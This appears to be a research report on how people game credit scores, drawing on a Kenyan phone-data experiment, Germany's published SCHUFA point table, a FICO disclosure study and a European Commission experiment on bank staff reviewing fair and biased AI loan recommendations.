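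Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid cash. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of each person's phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location.

Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a "challenge" that ran until the following Tuesday. In control weeks, the payment did not depend on what the participant did. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.)

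In the final stage, from November 2019 to January 2020, the app paid people for using their phones like a certain kind of person. One challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app's formula predicted from a participant's phone use that they had a high income. The ordinary version of the formula added about 0.6 of a shilling for each call they made and subtracted 0.4 for each text they sent.

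In this stage, the researchers randomly varied the formula and how much participants were told about it. The formula was either an ordinary one, fitted to behaviour in control weeks, or one adjusted for the gaming the researchers expected. Participants saw either the offer alone or the offer with the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

### The reward divided by the cost

In the researchers' model, a person gains from a higher score, but the burden of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change, so each extra text is more of a nuisance than the last. If each extra action earns b, and c measures how hard the behaviour is to change, then d extra actions bring a net gain of bd − ½cd². One more action earns b and adds about cd to the burden, so the person stops when the two are equal, at d = b/c. The change therefore doubles if b doubles and halves if c doubles.

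The researchers estimated c from the weeks when they rewarded a single behaviour. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a reward of one cent.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost (c) | Extra actions a week for a reward of 1 cent each (b/c) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
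| Getting a text from a further person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The estimates for single behaviours are imprecise. In a direct comparison, a reward of one cent per text led to 24.5 more texts a week, but the margin of error runs from 7 fewer to 56 more. Taken together, the estimates show clearly that people responded to the rewards. Their response grew roughly in proportion to the reward, as the model implies, though they reacted less to penalties.

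People who reported advanced technical skills found it 9 per cent easier to change their behaviour than the rest did. Counting all the differences between people, someone at the 90th percentile of ability to game the rule found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### An example with texts and calls

These differences reduce a score's accuracy more than the average change does. If everyone sent 20 extra texts, a lender could subtract 20 from each person's count and lose no accuracy, although everyone would have wasted some effort. When only some people send them, the lender can't tell people who normally text a lot from people who are doing it to raise their score.

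Suppose a lender sets credit limits using customers' weekly numbers of texts and calls. Each customer naturally sends either 10 or 30 texts a week and makes either 10 or 30 calls, and the four combinations are equally common. The right limit rises by 12 shillings for each text and 11 for each call. The cost of changing is 0.25 for texts and 2.25 for calls. Half the customers are willing to game the rule, and the rest never change their habits.

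An ordinary rule uses weights of 12 for texts and 11 for calls, which are right if nobody reacts. Once customers know the rule, the gamers send 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48 more texts and make 11 ÷ 2.25 = 4.9 more calls, which raises their limits by about 630 shillings. The lender can cut all limits by the average increase, 315 shillings, but the gamers will still get 315 too much and everyone else will get 315 too little.

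The best linear rule for this lender gives each text a weight of 4 and each call a weight of 9. The gamers now add only 16 texts and 4 calls, which raises their limits by 16 × 4 + 4 × 9 = 100 shillings. The lender then cuts all limits by 50, so the gamers' limits end up only 50 shillings higher than they would be without gaming, and everyone else's end up 50 lower.

The weight on texts falls so far because a gamer's gain from a behaviour is the weight times the change, b × b/c = b²/c. Cutting the weight on texts from 12 to 4 reduces that gain from 576 shillings to 64. Gamers gained only 54 shillings from calls under the original weight, so the lender has little reason to reduce the weight on calls.

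The new rule is less accurate for honest customers. Someone whose texts and calls are both 10 above average deserves 230 shillings more than the average customer but gets only 130 more. The table compares the rules by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared mistake, assuming that the lender gets the average limit right in each case.

| Rule | Error if nobody games (shillings) | Error if half the customers game (shillings) |
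|---|---|---|
| 12 per text, 11 per call | 0 | 315 |
| 4 per text, 9 per call | 82 | 96 |
| The same limit for everyone | 163 | 163 |

The adjusted rule works like insurance. It costs 82 shillings of accuracy if nobody games and saves 219 if half the customers do.

The best rule would change if gaming itself revealed something about a customer. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate a case where the people who should get more also find gaming easier. Gaming then improves the predictions, and the best rule puts more weight on the behaviours that people can manipulate. A lender might face the opposite case if the applicants most desperate for money put the most effort into gaming.

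### Why a lender might not keep the adjusted rule

Lenders often respond to gaming by refitting their models to newer data. If the invented lender did this under the adjusted rule, the weights would rise from 4 and 9 to about 6.4 and 9.6. The error would fall from 96 shillings to 91, then rise to 117 once customers reacted to the new weights. In a simulation with three behaviours, Björkegren and colleagues found that repeated refitting never produced stable weights. The rule swung between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easiest to change, and each version looked accurate until people responded to it.

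A lender therefore benefits from the adjusted rule only if it keeps using it even when its latest data favour another. In their slides *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik distinguish scorers that can commit to a rule, such as a government or a search engine, from competitive markets. They put credit scores in the second group, where the market settles on whatever use of the scores is best after people have reacted. A lender that kept the weights at 4 and 9 could lose good customers to a rival that refitted its model.

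### How participants responded to the formula

Participants who saw the ordinary income formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts that week than in control weeks. Both changes raised their pay, but neither is statistically significant. The model's prediction, b/c, was 1.3 more calls and 11 fewer texts, which is roughly right for texts but perhaps far too low for calls.

People who saw only the offer did not guess the formula. On average they made fewer calls and sent more texts, which would have lowered their pay, but these changes are not significant either. Across all the formulas in the final stage, 75 per cent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when participants could see the formula, compared with 39 per cent when they could not.

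The researchers then compared what the app paid each person with what it should have paid, given the person's actual income or other characteristic. The table shows the root mean squared error across all the characteristics.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reward for changing | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
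| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| The model's forecast for disclosure | $7.78 | $4.02 |

As in the invented example, the adjusted rule was slightly worse, by 8 cents, when nobody had a reason to game it. When participants knew the formula, its error was 11 per cent lower than the ordinary rule's, a statistically significant difference. For the income challenge alone, its error was 5 per cent lower, but each rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

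Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent. Björkegren and colleagues report an increase of only 9.3 per cent for a scorer who also switches to the adjusted rule, but this compares the disclosed adjusted rule with the hidden ordinary one. Compared with its own hidden version, the adjusted rule's error rose by 11 per cent. A 2020 version of the paper was called *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, and the newer title, which replaces "proof" with "robust", fits these results better.

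The size of the improvement may not be typical. The researchers selected characteristics partly on whether the ordinary and adjusted rules for them differed enough, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. They acknowledge in the appendix that this favours characteristics whose rules are more sensitive to manipulation. The model also greatly overestimated the ordinary rule's error once people knew the rule, although it forecast the adjusted rule's error well.

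The app was also poor at predicting income to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, so using it would reduce the error by only a little over 1 per cent compared with paying everyone the same amount. The income challenge is therefore better evidence of how people react to a formula than of how much accuracy a good credit score would lose.

One possible flaw is that some participants had already been paid for the same behaviours in earlier weeks, and the researchers had used their reactions to build the adjusted rule. Without those people, the result hardly changed, and the errors after disclosure were $4.68 for the ordinary rule and $4.11 for the adjusted one.

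### Gaming and improvement

The Kenyan experiment could treat every reaction as gaming because making more calls could not change the income a participant had already reported. In lending, a person who reacts to a score may also become a better borrower. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people listed the hope of larger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile-money accounts. Building up savings gives a borrower more to repay a loan with, but the lender may see the same balance from someone who games the score by borrowing from a cousin for a day.

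Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can encourage improvement rather than gaming. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and the scorer sees only the measures those actions affect.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on their account balance and on how regularly money comes in. An hour of extra paid work adds 2 points to each measure. An hour spent borrowing from relatives adds 3 points to the balance alone, and an hour spent moving money in and out adds 3 points to regularity alone. If the score uses only the balance, an hour of borrowing earns 3 points and an hour of work earns 2, so the applicant does better by borrowing. If the score adds the two measures together, an hour of work earns 4 points and either trick earns 3, so the applicant works.

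If each trick instead adds 5 points, half an hour on each raises both measures by 2.5 points, while an hour of work raises them by 2. No sensible rule based on these measures can make work the better choice, because the applicant can do better on both by cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some rule will encourage the desired actions unless effort can be moved from them to other actions in a way that improves the measures. They also prove that if any rule that never penalises better measures can encourage the desired actions, a weighted sum of the measures can too.

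A lender has a reason to be careful with the Kenyan method, because the adjusted rule usually puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change, whether or not changing them does any good. If applicants could easily save a little more, and doing so helped them repay, reducing the weight on savings would weaken a useful incentive. To avoid this, the lender would have to measure both how much people change their behaviour and how the change affects repayment.

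### Who pays for a higher cut-off

The Kenyan app paid a little more for each rewarded action, but many lenders simply approve or refuse. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues analysed this kind of decision in *Strategic Classification* (2015) as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people. A "Contestant" sees the rule and changes his or her data only if acceptance is worth more than the cost of the change. The Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original data, so it chooses its rule with these reactions in mind.

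The invented scorecard at the start of this report had a cut-off of 130. Suppose that any applicant can add up to 20 points, and that a loan is worth the trouble of doing so. Then everyone with a natural score of at least 110 will pass. The lender can restore its original selection by raising the cut-off to 150, because only people with a natural score of at least 130 can reach it.

Daniel, who scored exactly 130, now needs 20 more points to get a loan he would have received before. He could gain them by moving some card debt to a lender that does not report to the bureau, so that he appears to use less than 30 per cent of his credit limits. The lender would select borrowers as accurately as before, but Daniel would have spent effort and money for nothing.

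Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get as close as desired to the best possible accuracy for a class of costs they call separable. In the simplest case, the cost of a change is the difference in price between a person's starting point and end point. In their example, a school favours children from homes with many books, and going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books.

For costs in general, they showed that finding an approximately best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even a locally optimal rule, one that no small adjustment would improve, is hard to find in general. These results concern the worst cases and would not stop a lender from finding a good rule based on a few measures. The Kenyan formulas used at most three.

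The burden that Daniel bears can fall unevenly on different groups. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli and colleagues (2018) used a sample of 301,536 credit scores to examine the effects on Black and white Americans. They scaled the scores from 0 to 100 and used a cut-off of 58, a typical requirement for a loan at the best rates. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) reports that rules meeting standard measures of fairness still left Black applicants with higher manipulation costs. The calculation assumes that gaining a point is equally hard for everyone, so the gap comes from where applicants start relative to the cut-off. If gaining a point were harder for poorer applicants, the burden on them would be greater still.

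Helping disadvantaged applicants with these costs may not solve the problem. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) gives an example in which a scorer subsidises the disadvantaged group's costs and that group is still no better off. Both groups and the scorer would have done better if nobody could have manipulated the data. A subsidy can fail if the scorer raises the cut-off in response, so that people use the help just to keep up.

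Subsidising real improvement looks more promising. In the simulations in *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), nearly everyone chose to improve and almost nobody manipulated as the subsidy approached the full cost of improving. Strong subsidies also greatly reduced the gaps between groups. Weaker ones mainly helped people who could already improve cheaply, most of them from the advantaged group. The study leaves open whether a lender would gain enough to pay for such a subsidy.

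### From a paid app to a loan

The Kenyan participants who saw the formula knew more about their score than most loan applicants do. The researchers limited each formula to three behaviours, partly so that people could read it on a small screen, and supplied a calculator. Applicants can know a real score that well only if the scorer publishes how it is calculated, as the German credit bureau SCHUFA did in 2026.

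Keeping the formula secret seems to have protected the app against ordinary users for at least a week, since those who had to guess the formula mostly guessed wrong. Secrecy is less likely to stop someone with 30 SIM cards and several months to experiment. Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, and Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

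The incentives were also different. The app's average weekly payment was close to the size of a typical Kenyan digital loan, about $4.80, but participants could keep the money. A borrower has to repay a loan, usually with a charge, so a $5 loan is worth much less than $5 in cash. In the model, people change their behaviour less when the reward is smaller. But a better score may be worth more effort if it helps a borrower get many loans.

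The Kenyan formulas rewarded almost any participant for one more call, but an applicant far below a cut-off gains nothing from a few extra points. The strongest reactions to a cut-off should therefore come from people just below it, as with the loan officers at the European bank.

Some applicants can't afford to change their behaviour even when the reward would exceed the cost. The model compares costs with rewards but sets no limit on what a person can spend. Sending a few more texts costs little, but an applicant who could get a cheaper loan by first paying off a credit card still has to find the money. The most affordable changes may therefore be the least useful for predicting whether someone will repay.

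A week is also too short to show how people would behave over years of borrowing. They might share advice or find software that sends texts automatically, which would make gaming the score easier. They might also lose interest once the novelty wore off. Other changes, such as paying down debt, take longer than a week. Over time the lender also sees whether the borrower repays earlier loans, a record that is hard to fake because the borrower has to repay to build it.

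A lender could test most of this by disclosing its formula to randomly chosen applicants and tracking their loans. If applicants who raised their scores after seeing the formula repaid as well as others with the same new score, their changes would be mostly improvement, whereas repaying no better than their old scores predicted would indicate gaming. The Kenyan app made no loans, so this comparison was not possible there.

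## A published score that applicants can calculate: SCHUFA in 2026

The Kenyan researchers disclosed their formulas to small groups of people for a week at a time. On 17 March 2026, Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, did something similar for almost every adult in the country by introducing a score that people can calculate themselves by adding up points. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, and roughly 11,000 companies, including banks, online shops and phone companies, consult it, according to Jäger's *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (2026), a guide for the consumer-finance site Biallo.

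SCHUFA previously kept its formula secret. In 2022 it launched an online simulator covering 1,800 combinations of answers, but Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology site, pointed out that the formula was still secret. The old method used about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal, and the new one uses twelve criteria. The change followed European court rulings on credit scoring. A briefing on the legal-news site Mondaq lists SCHUFA's four principles for the new score: explainability, transparency, fairness and "influenceability". A scorer worried mainly about gaming would see influenceability as a weakness.

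### Twelve criteria and one customer

Lena is an invented customer who pays her bills and has no loans. She moved house eight months ago. In the past year she applied for two current accounts, several months apart, and three online shops checked her SCHUFA record (which SCHUFA calls an enquiry) when she ordered goods on invoice. Over the next year, she applies for no accounts and pays for her online orders immediately, so no shop makes an enquiry.

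| Criterion | Points | Lena before | Lena after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | none: 264; settled: 100, then 135 after one year and 152 after two; unpaid: no score | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | under 3 months: 0; 4 years: 23; 10 years: 49; 20 years: 69; no contract: 18 | 49 | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | under 6 months: 0; 1 year: 23; 5 years: 59; 15 years: 81; no card: 24 | 59 | 59 |
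| Time at current address | under 7 months: 0; 7 months: 6; 10 years: 63; 20 years: 94 | 6 | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | under 1 year: 0; over 2 years, or no credit line: 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | none: 117; one: 82; two: 44; three or more: 0 | 44 | 117 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | none or one: 99; two: 71; three: 40; four or more: 0 | 40 | 99 |
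| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | none: 66; three or more: 0 | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | no loan, or up to 3 years: 61; over 6 years: 0 | 61 | 61 |
| Credit status | open or badly ended instalment loan: 0; no loan: 9; loan fully repaid: 19 | 9 | 9 |
| Property loan or guarantee | no: 0; yes: 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity check | not reported: 0; reported: 38 | 38 | 38 |
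| **Total** | | **672** | **804** |

The table shows only some of the steps for criteria with longer scales. The highest possible total is 999. The last column leaves out the few points Lena would also earn for the extra year at her address.

According to Expatica, a guide for foreigners living in Germany, SCHUFA calls a score of 642 to 708 "acceptable", 709 to 775 "good" and 776 or more "outstanding". Lena has therefore moved up two classes. The higher score would reflect a lower risk if she had been applying for accounts because she was short of money and stopped because her finances recovered, but not if she had simply read the rules. She gets 804 points either way, because none of the criteria measures income or savings.

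SCHUFA includes enquiries because people who apply for many accounts and cards default more often. It puts their weight at about 20 per cent, down from 40 per cent in its earlier score for banks. The two enquiry criteria account for 216 of the 999 points, which is consistent with that figure.

### What an applicant can do about each criterion

The next table sorts the criteria by the main thing an applicant can do about each one. It uses the distinction between improvement, which makes a person more likely to repay, and gaming, which doesn't.

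| What the applicant can do | Criterion | Improvement or gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on time | Payment defaults | Improvement |
| | Credit status | Improvement if she repays a loan she already has; gaming if she takes out a small loan just to repay it |
| | Longest remaining term | Improvement if she pays off debt early and can afford to |
| Apply for less | Enquiries for accounts and cards | Improvement if she needs less credit; gaming if she only avoids switching banks |
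| | Enquiries from outside banking | Improvement if she stops overspending; gaming if she buys as much on credit elsewhere |
| | Instalment loans taken out | Improvement if she borrows less; gaming if she puts the same debt into one loan |
| | Newest credit line | Improvement if she would have run up debts on it; otherwise gaming |
| Open or keep accounts | Oldest bank contract | Gaming if she keeps an unwanted account for its age |
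| | Oldest credit card | Gaming if she keeps an unwanted card for its age |
| | Property loan or guarantee | Gaming if she guarantees a relative's loan for the points, which also adds to her risk |
| | Identity check | Strictly gaming, but closer to completing her record |
| Only wait | Time at current address | Neither if she would have stayed anyway; gaming if she turns down a move |

Paying on time is the most valuable thing an applicant can do. SCHUFA gives no score to someone with an unpaid default, and a settled default stays on file for three years. Someone who settles a default today gets 164 points fewer than someone with a clean record. The gap narrows to 129 points after a year and 112 after two, then disappears when SCHUFA deletes the entry. A late payment normally counts as a default only after the company has sent two written reminders and waited at least four weeks after the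 first. Ruth, who missed a payment while in hospital, might have kept a clean record if she came home in time to pay.

Opening a first credit card to build a record lowers the score before it raises it. Someone without a card gets 24 points for card age. If he takes one out, he loses those points and, if he had made no other enquiry that year, another 35 for the enquiry, so his score falls by 59. After a year the enquiry no longer counts and the card is worth 23 points, which leaves him one point below where he started. By the fifth year he is 35 points above it. A first card might therefore help someone who plans to borrow in five years, but someone who needs a loan next month is better off without one.

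Some of SCHUFA's advice encourages changes that may not reduce risk. SCHUFA tells people to apply for accounts and cards within a limited period, because it counts all applications made within 28 days as one. If Lena had made her two applications within 28 days of each other, she would have scored 38 points more with the same accounts. SCHUFA also recommends taking one large loan instead of several small ones. Three loans of €3,000 create the same debt as one of €9,000, but a borrower with three loans gets no points on the criterion for new loans. However, if the large loan runs for more than six years, the borrower loses 61 points that they would have kept with three short loans.

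The limits also create odd incentives. An applicant loses 44 points for a third application for an account or card but none for a fourth, because their score on that criterion is already zero. After the third application, this criterion gives them no reason to stop applying.

### Complaints about the new score

Before the reform, vzbv (2023), the federation of German consumer organisations, objected that people could not tell how the data about them affected their scores. Now that the scoring rules are public, people can challenge particular ones. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) examines complaints that consumer advice centres received between March and May 2026. The centres selected especially striking cases, so the report cannot show how common the problems are.

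One man said he had more than €300,000 available and no debts, yet his score was 695. That score may be correct, because SCHUFA gives no points for savings. Another complained that people seemed to do better the longer they lived on credit. This is partly true, because a 15-year-old card earns 57 points more than having no card. But someone who has never had a card or a loan can still reach 877, well inside the top class. So the man with €300,000 must have lost many of his points for other reasons, perhaps recent enquiries or a short time at his address.

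Several people objected to losing points for moving house or changing banks. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one asked. SCHUFA replies that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. Even if that is true on average, the rule can produce a bad result for someone who moves to take a better job. Someone who moves after ten years at one address loses 63 points. If they buy the new home with a mortgage, SCHUFA adds 55 points for the property loan, so on these two criteria they are 8 points worse off at first.

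Switching banks can lower a customer's score by more than the effect of the enquiry. If she closes her oldest account to avoid fees, data-protection rules may limit how long SCHUFA can count its history, and she could lose the benefit of years as a reliable customer. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on solutions.

A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the normal circumstances of his age as risks. SCHUFA told Jäger that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 had a good or outstanding score, and that a score could improve quickly. The points make the two-thirds figure plausible. For example, a young man might have a clean record, a four-year-old bank contract and seven months at his address. With no card or loans, few enquiries and a reported identity check, he would score 743, which is "good". One application for a new account would lower his score to 708, which is only "acceptable".

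SCHUFA says it does not use age itself, but young people have had less time to earn points for old accounts and addresses. A woman of 50 who settled a default last month could outscore the young man if she has had a bank account and the same address for at least 20 years and a credit card for 15. With the same points as him on the other eight criteria, she would score 770, 27 more than he does. Her long record may make her the safer customer despite the default, but to find out, SCHUFA would need to compare how often people like each of them go on to default.

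Other people complained about things that publication hadn't made clear. Some who asked why their score had dropped got only a general explanation, and one was told only that his score was correct and could not change. Applicants also can't fully control enquiries from companies outside banking. SCHUFA explains that each company decides for itself whether to check a customer, and may do so because the customer is new or has placed a large order. Lena therefore can't tell which of her orders will lead to an enquiry, although she knows how much an enquiry would lower her score.

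A person who calculates the new score may also find that the lender uses a different one. Jäger reports that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business customers were to use the new score at first, and half by the end of 2026, while banks would not apply it until 2028. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia objects that, in the meantime, people cannot tell which score a company is using or how it was worked out. Even a lender that uses the new score can add its own checks on income and set its own cut-off. vzbv wants people to be able to find out how the score affects their chances of getting a loan or phone contract.

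Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to choose providers and contracts with the score in mind. Neither vzbv's report nor SCHUFA's explanations of the criteria measure how many people have changed their behaviour. A proper measurement will take time because the enquiry criteria cover the previous twelve months. Someone who became more careful on the day of the reform will not have a full year of fewer enquiries until March 2027, and lenders must then wait to see whether such people repay more reliably.

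### American borrowers who saw their scores

The best evidence that seeing a score can lead to real improvement comes from the United States. For *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior* (2021), Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 people who had borrowed from the student lender Sallie Mae. The lender emailed some of them every quarter to say they could look up their FICO score on its website. Late payments fell significantly among these borrowers, and their scores rose.

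Paying on time counts as improvement here because it is the behaviour the score predicts. An earlier version, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2018), also found that borrowers who got the emails were more likely to have at least one revolving account, such as a credit card. This is harder to interpret, because some may have opened a card to build up their record, while others may have wanted to borrow more.

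With so many borrowers, even a tiny average reduction in late payments could be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that the emails made much difference. The average also includes many people who ignored the emails. According to Delaware Business Now (2018), a local news site, the emails made people 65 per cent more likely to look at their scores. If 10 in 100 people would have looked anyway, the emails led another 6.5 to look. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, their effect on those extra viewers was about 15 times the average.

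In a survey, borrowers who received the emails were less likely to overestimate their FICO scores. Looking at the score might therefore help by showing some people that their credit is worse than they thought. But an email from a lender may also remind people that they have a loan to repay. Comparing these emails with ones that mentioned the loan but not the score would help separate the two effects.

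The emails told borrowers where to find their score but not how to calculate it from a table of points. The experiment therefore supports giving people access to their scores, which a bureau can do while keeping its formula secret.

### Borrowing someone else's credit history

American consumers have also found ways to game a score without knowing its formula. A cardholder can add another person to an account as an authorised user, and the account's history may then appear in that person's credit file. Parents often do this to help their children. Some companies also sell places on strangers' old, well-managed accounts, usually to people who will never use the card. This improves the buyer's file without making the buyer any more likely to repay.

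FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore authorised users. That would have stopped the trade, but it would also have taken away credit history from spouses and children who really shared an account. In 2008 FICO decided to keep counting authorised users after all, while trying to limit the benefit of paid arrangements.

The SCHUFA points show how valuable such a purchase could be. Someone with no bank contract or credit card gets 18 points under the bank contract criterion and 24 under the credit card criterion. If SCHUFA credited that person with a stranger's 20-year-old card, which would count under both, the points would rise to 69 and 81, a gain of 108 without any change in the person's finances. A similar trick with current accounts would not work, because under SCHUFA's rules, accounts that a person uses but does not hold do not affect the score.

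### Whether to publish the formula

The argument for secrecy is that people who know a formula will change whatever it measures, which makes it harder for lenders to tell who is likely to repay. The Kenyan experiment supports both claims and suggests that secrecy can stop ordinary users from gaming the formula, at least for a short time.

Secrecy works less well against people who only need to know roughly what counts. Buyers of old card histories only needed to know that a long, clean record helps, not FICO's exact formula. The damage from publication also depends on how easily applicants can change what the score measures. Nobody can produce a 20-year-old bank account in a week, and SCHUFA gives more points for paying bills than for anything else. Enquiries are much easier to change, as Lena's 132 extra points show, so SCHUFA should expect most of the gaming there.

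Publishing a formula can make a score less accurate even if nobody games it. A score that people can add up by hand has to be simple, and SCHUFA went from about 250 data points to twelve. If the discarded data helped to predict defaults, lenders lost that information when the new score began. A fall in accuracy after March 2026 could therefore come from the loss of data or from applicants changing their behaviour.

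SCHUFA argues that openness will let people prepare for a meeting with their bank and discuss the score on an equal footing. This is more convincing once the bank uses the new score, though customers will still need to know the bank's own rules. The evidence that openness helps people build credit is stronger for some actions than for others. The FICO experiment suggests that people who can see their score pay on time more often, but it doesn't show that they benefit from knowing how many points they will lose by changing banks. Some may stay with an expensive bank to protect their score and so have less money to repay a loan.

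The case for openness is strongest when the data are wrong. Germans already had a right to a free copy of their SCHUFA data, and Jäger describes errors that such a copy can reveal, such as mistaken identity or a paid debt that still appears as unpaid. With the published points, people can also see which errors are worth correcting. A debt wrongly marked as unpaid leaves a person without any score, while a missing identity check lowers the score by 38 points and a wrong moving date can lower it by up to 94. But errors can still be hard to correct. One man told his advice centre that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong length of time at his address and would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence.

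## Bank staff given fair and biased recommendations: the European Commission's experiment

People who know the SCHUFA formula can find mistakes in their own records, but they can't tell from one decision whether a system treats women or foreigners worse than others. Lenders and lawmakers often expect staff to catch such bias, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly for this reason. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether staff do. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending or hiring decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, some from an AI that ignored both, and the rest decided alone.

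### Lending 100 points to a stranger

In February 2023 the researchers first recruited 528 adults from the general population of the two countries to play borrowers in a game. If a banker lent them 100 points, worth €4.30, an investment would turn the loan into 300 points, and they could return any amount of that. On average they chose to return 108 points. They also added up numbers for five minutes, which gave the researchers a measure of performance for the hiring decisions.

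That summer, 705 bank staff each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. They saw six facts about each person: gender, age group, nationality, education, income and an "interview" score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. Each banker's bonus depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers repaid, and averaged €4.40.

Before choosing, the bankers stated how important each of the six facts was to them and which type of applicant they preferred. The researchers could then compare these preferences with the bankers' choices.

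### The two AIs

Gaudeul and colleagues trained both AIs on the 528 applicants' results. The biased AI used all six facts and gave better grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. The fair AI used the same method without gender and nationality. The researchers removed these two facts because the software they had first tried, which adjusts the training data, could not protect both groups at once.

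Experts at a later workshop pointed out that leaving out a fact such as gender does not guarantee fairness. If women earn less than men on average, an AI that gives higher grades for higher incomes will still tend to give women lower grades. The fair AI was therefore fair only in the sense that it never used gender or nationality directly.

Staff could see the basis for both AIs' recommendations, because the screen showed plus and minus signs beside each fact and an overall grade for each applicant. With the biased AI, a banker could see a plus beside "Male" and a minus beside "Female". The researchers told staff using the biased AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told the other group that their AI minimised the influence of gender and nationality.

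To measure discrimination, Gaudeul and colleagues estimated how much an applicant's gender or nationality changed the chance that staff would choose them, after allowing for other facts about the applicant. For example, if staff choose the woman in 54 of 100 pairs of a woman and a man who are otherwise alike, they favour women, because an even-handed group would choose her about 50 times. The researchers then compared these preferences among staff with the biased AI, the fair AI and no AI.

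### Advice that staff mostly ignored

The table shows how much the chosen borrowers repaid on each 100-point loan, and how much the bankers would have received by always following the AI.

| Lending group | Bankers | Repaid by the borrowers they chose | Repaid by the borrowers the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 225 | 109.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 239 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Biased AI | 241 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

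The bankers who decided alone did no better than someone picking at random, and having an AI didn't help. Following the biased AI every time would have earned ten more points per loan, or about 43 cents. This figure probably overstates how well the AI performs, because the researchers trained it on the same people it then assessed and did not test it on new ones.

Across lending and hiring, staff followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, and they followed the biased AI as often as the fair one. Staff chose between two applicants, so random choices would have matched the AI's recommendation half the time. Some of the remaining agreement would have occurred without any advice, because staff and the AI both favoured applicants with good interview scores. But after the researchers controlled for interview scores and similar information, a better grade from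 the AI still made staff more likely to choose an applicant, so the advice had some influence.

Oversight therefore failed to filter out the biased AI, but not because staff followed it blindly. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, would have produced a figure much higher than 55 per cent. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that staff showed algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when following it would bring better results.

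Weak influence can still change who gets a loan if it always pushes the same way. Suppose staff alone would choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs, and the AI's advice switches five of those choices to the man, so that staff choose the woman in only 47. No single reviewer would notice this from 12 decisions, and a bank would have to compare many decisions to find it.

### What happened to women and Italians

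Without an AI, bank staff showed no clear bias by gender, nationality or age, though they gave more weight to income than the hiring staff did. So there was little discrimination in lending for the fair AI to correct. The main comparison of the fair and biased AIs combines lending with hiring, so the effects in lending alone may have been larger or smaller.

In the combined data, staff without an AI favoured women over men, and the fair AI removed this preference. Gaudeul and colleagues report in the conference paper that the biased AI led staff to discriminate against women instead. In the Commission report's main comparison, the biased AI weakened the bias against men but reversed it only among male staff. In both accounts the biased AI shifted choices towards men, but it is less certain that staff as a whole ended up discriminating against women.

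The biased AI also made staff less likely to choose Italians, particularly when the staff were Italian. The fair AI did not remove German staff's bias against Italians. It gave no grade for nationality, but staff could still see each applicant's nationality and act on it.

The biases of staff and AI sometimes offset each other and sometimes added up. An AI that favoured men partly cancelled the staff's preference for women, which brought the outcome closer to equal treatment by accident. Without that preference, the same AI would have introduced discrimination.

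### Whether staff rejected advice selectively

People's stated preferences affected their choices. For example, the more strongly someone said they preferred Italians, the more often they chose them. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that staff overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the biased AI more often when it favoured those applicants too.

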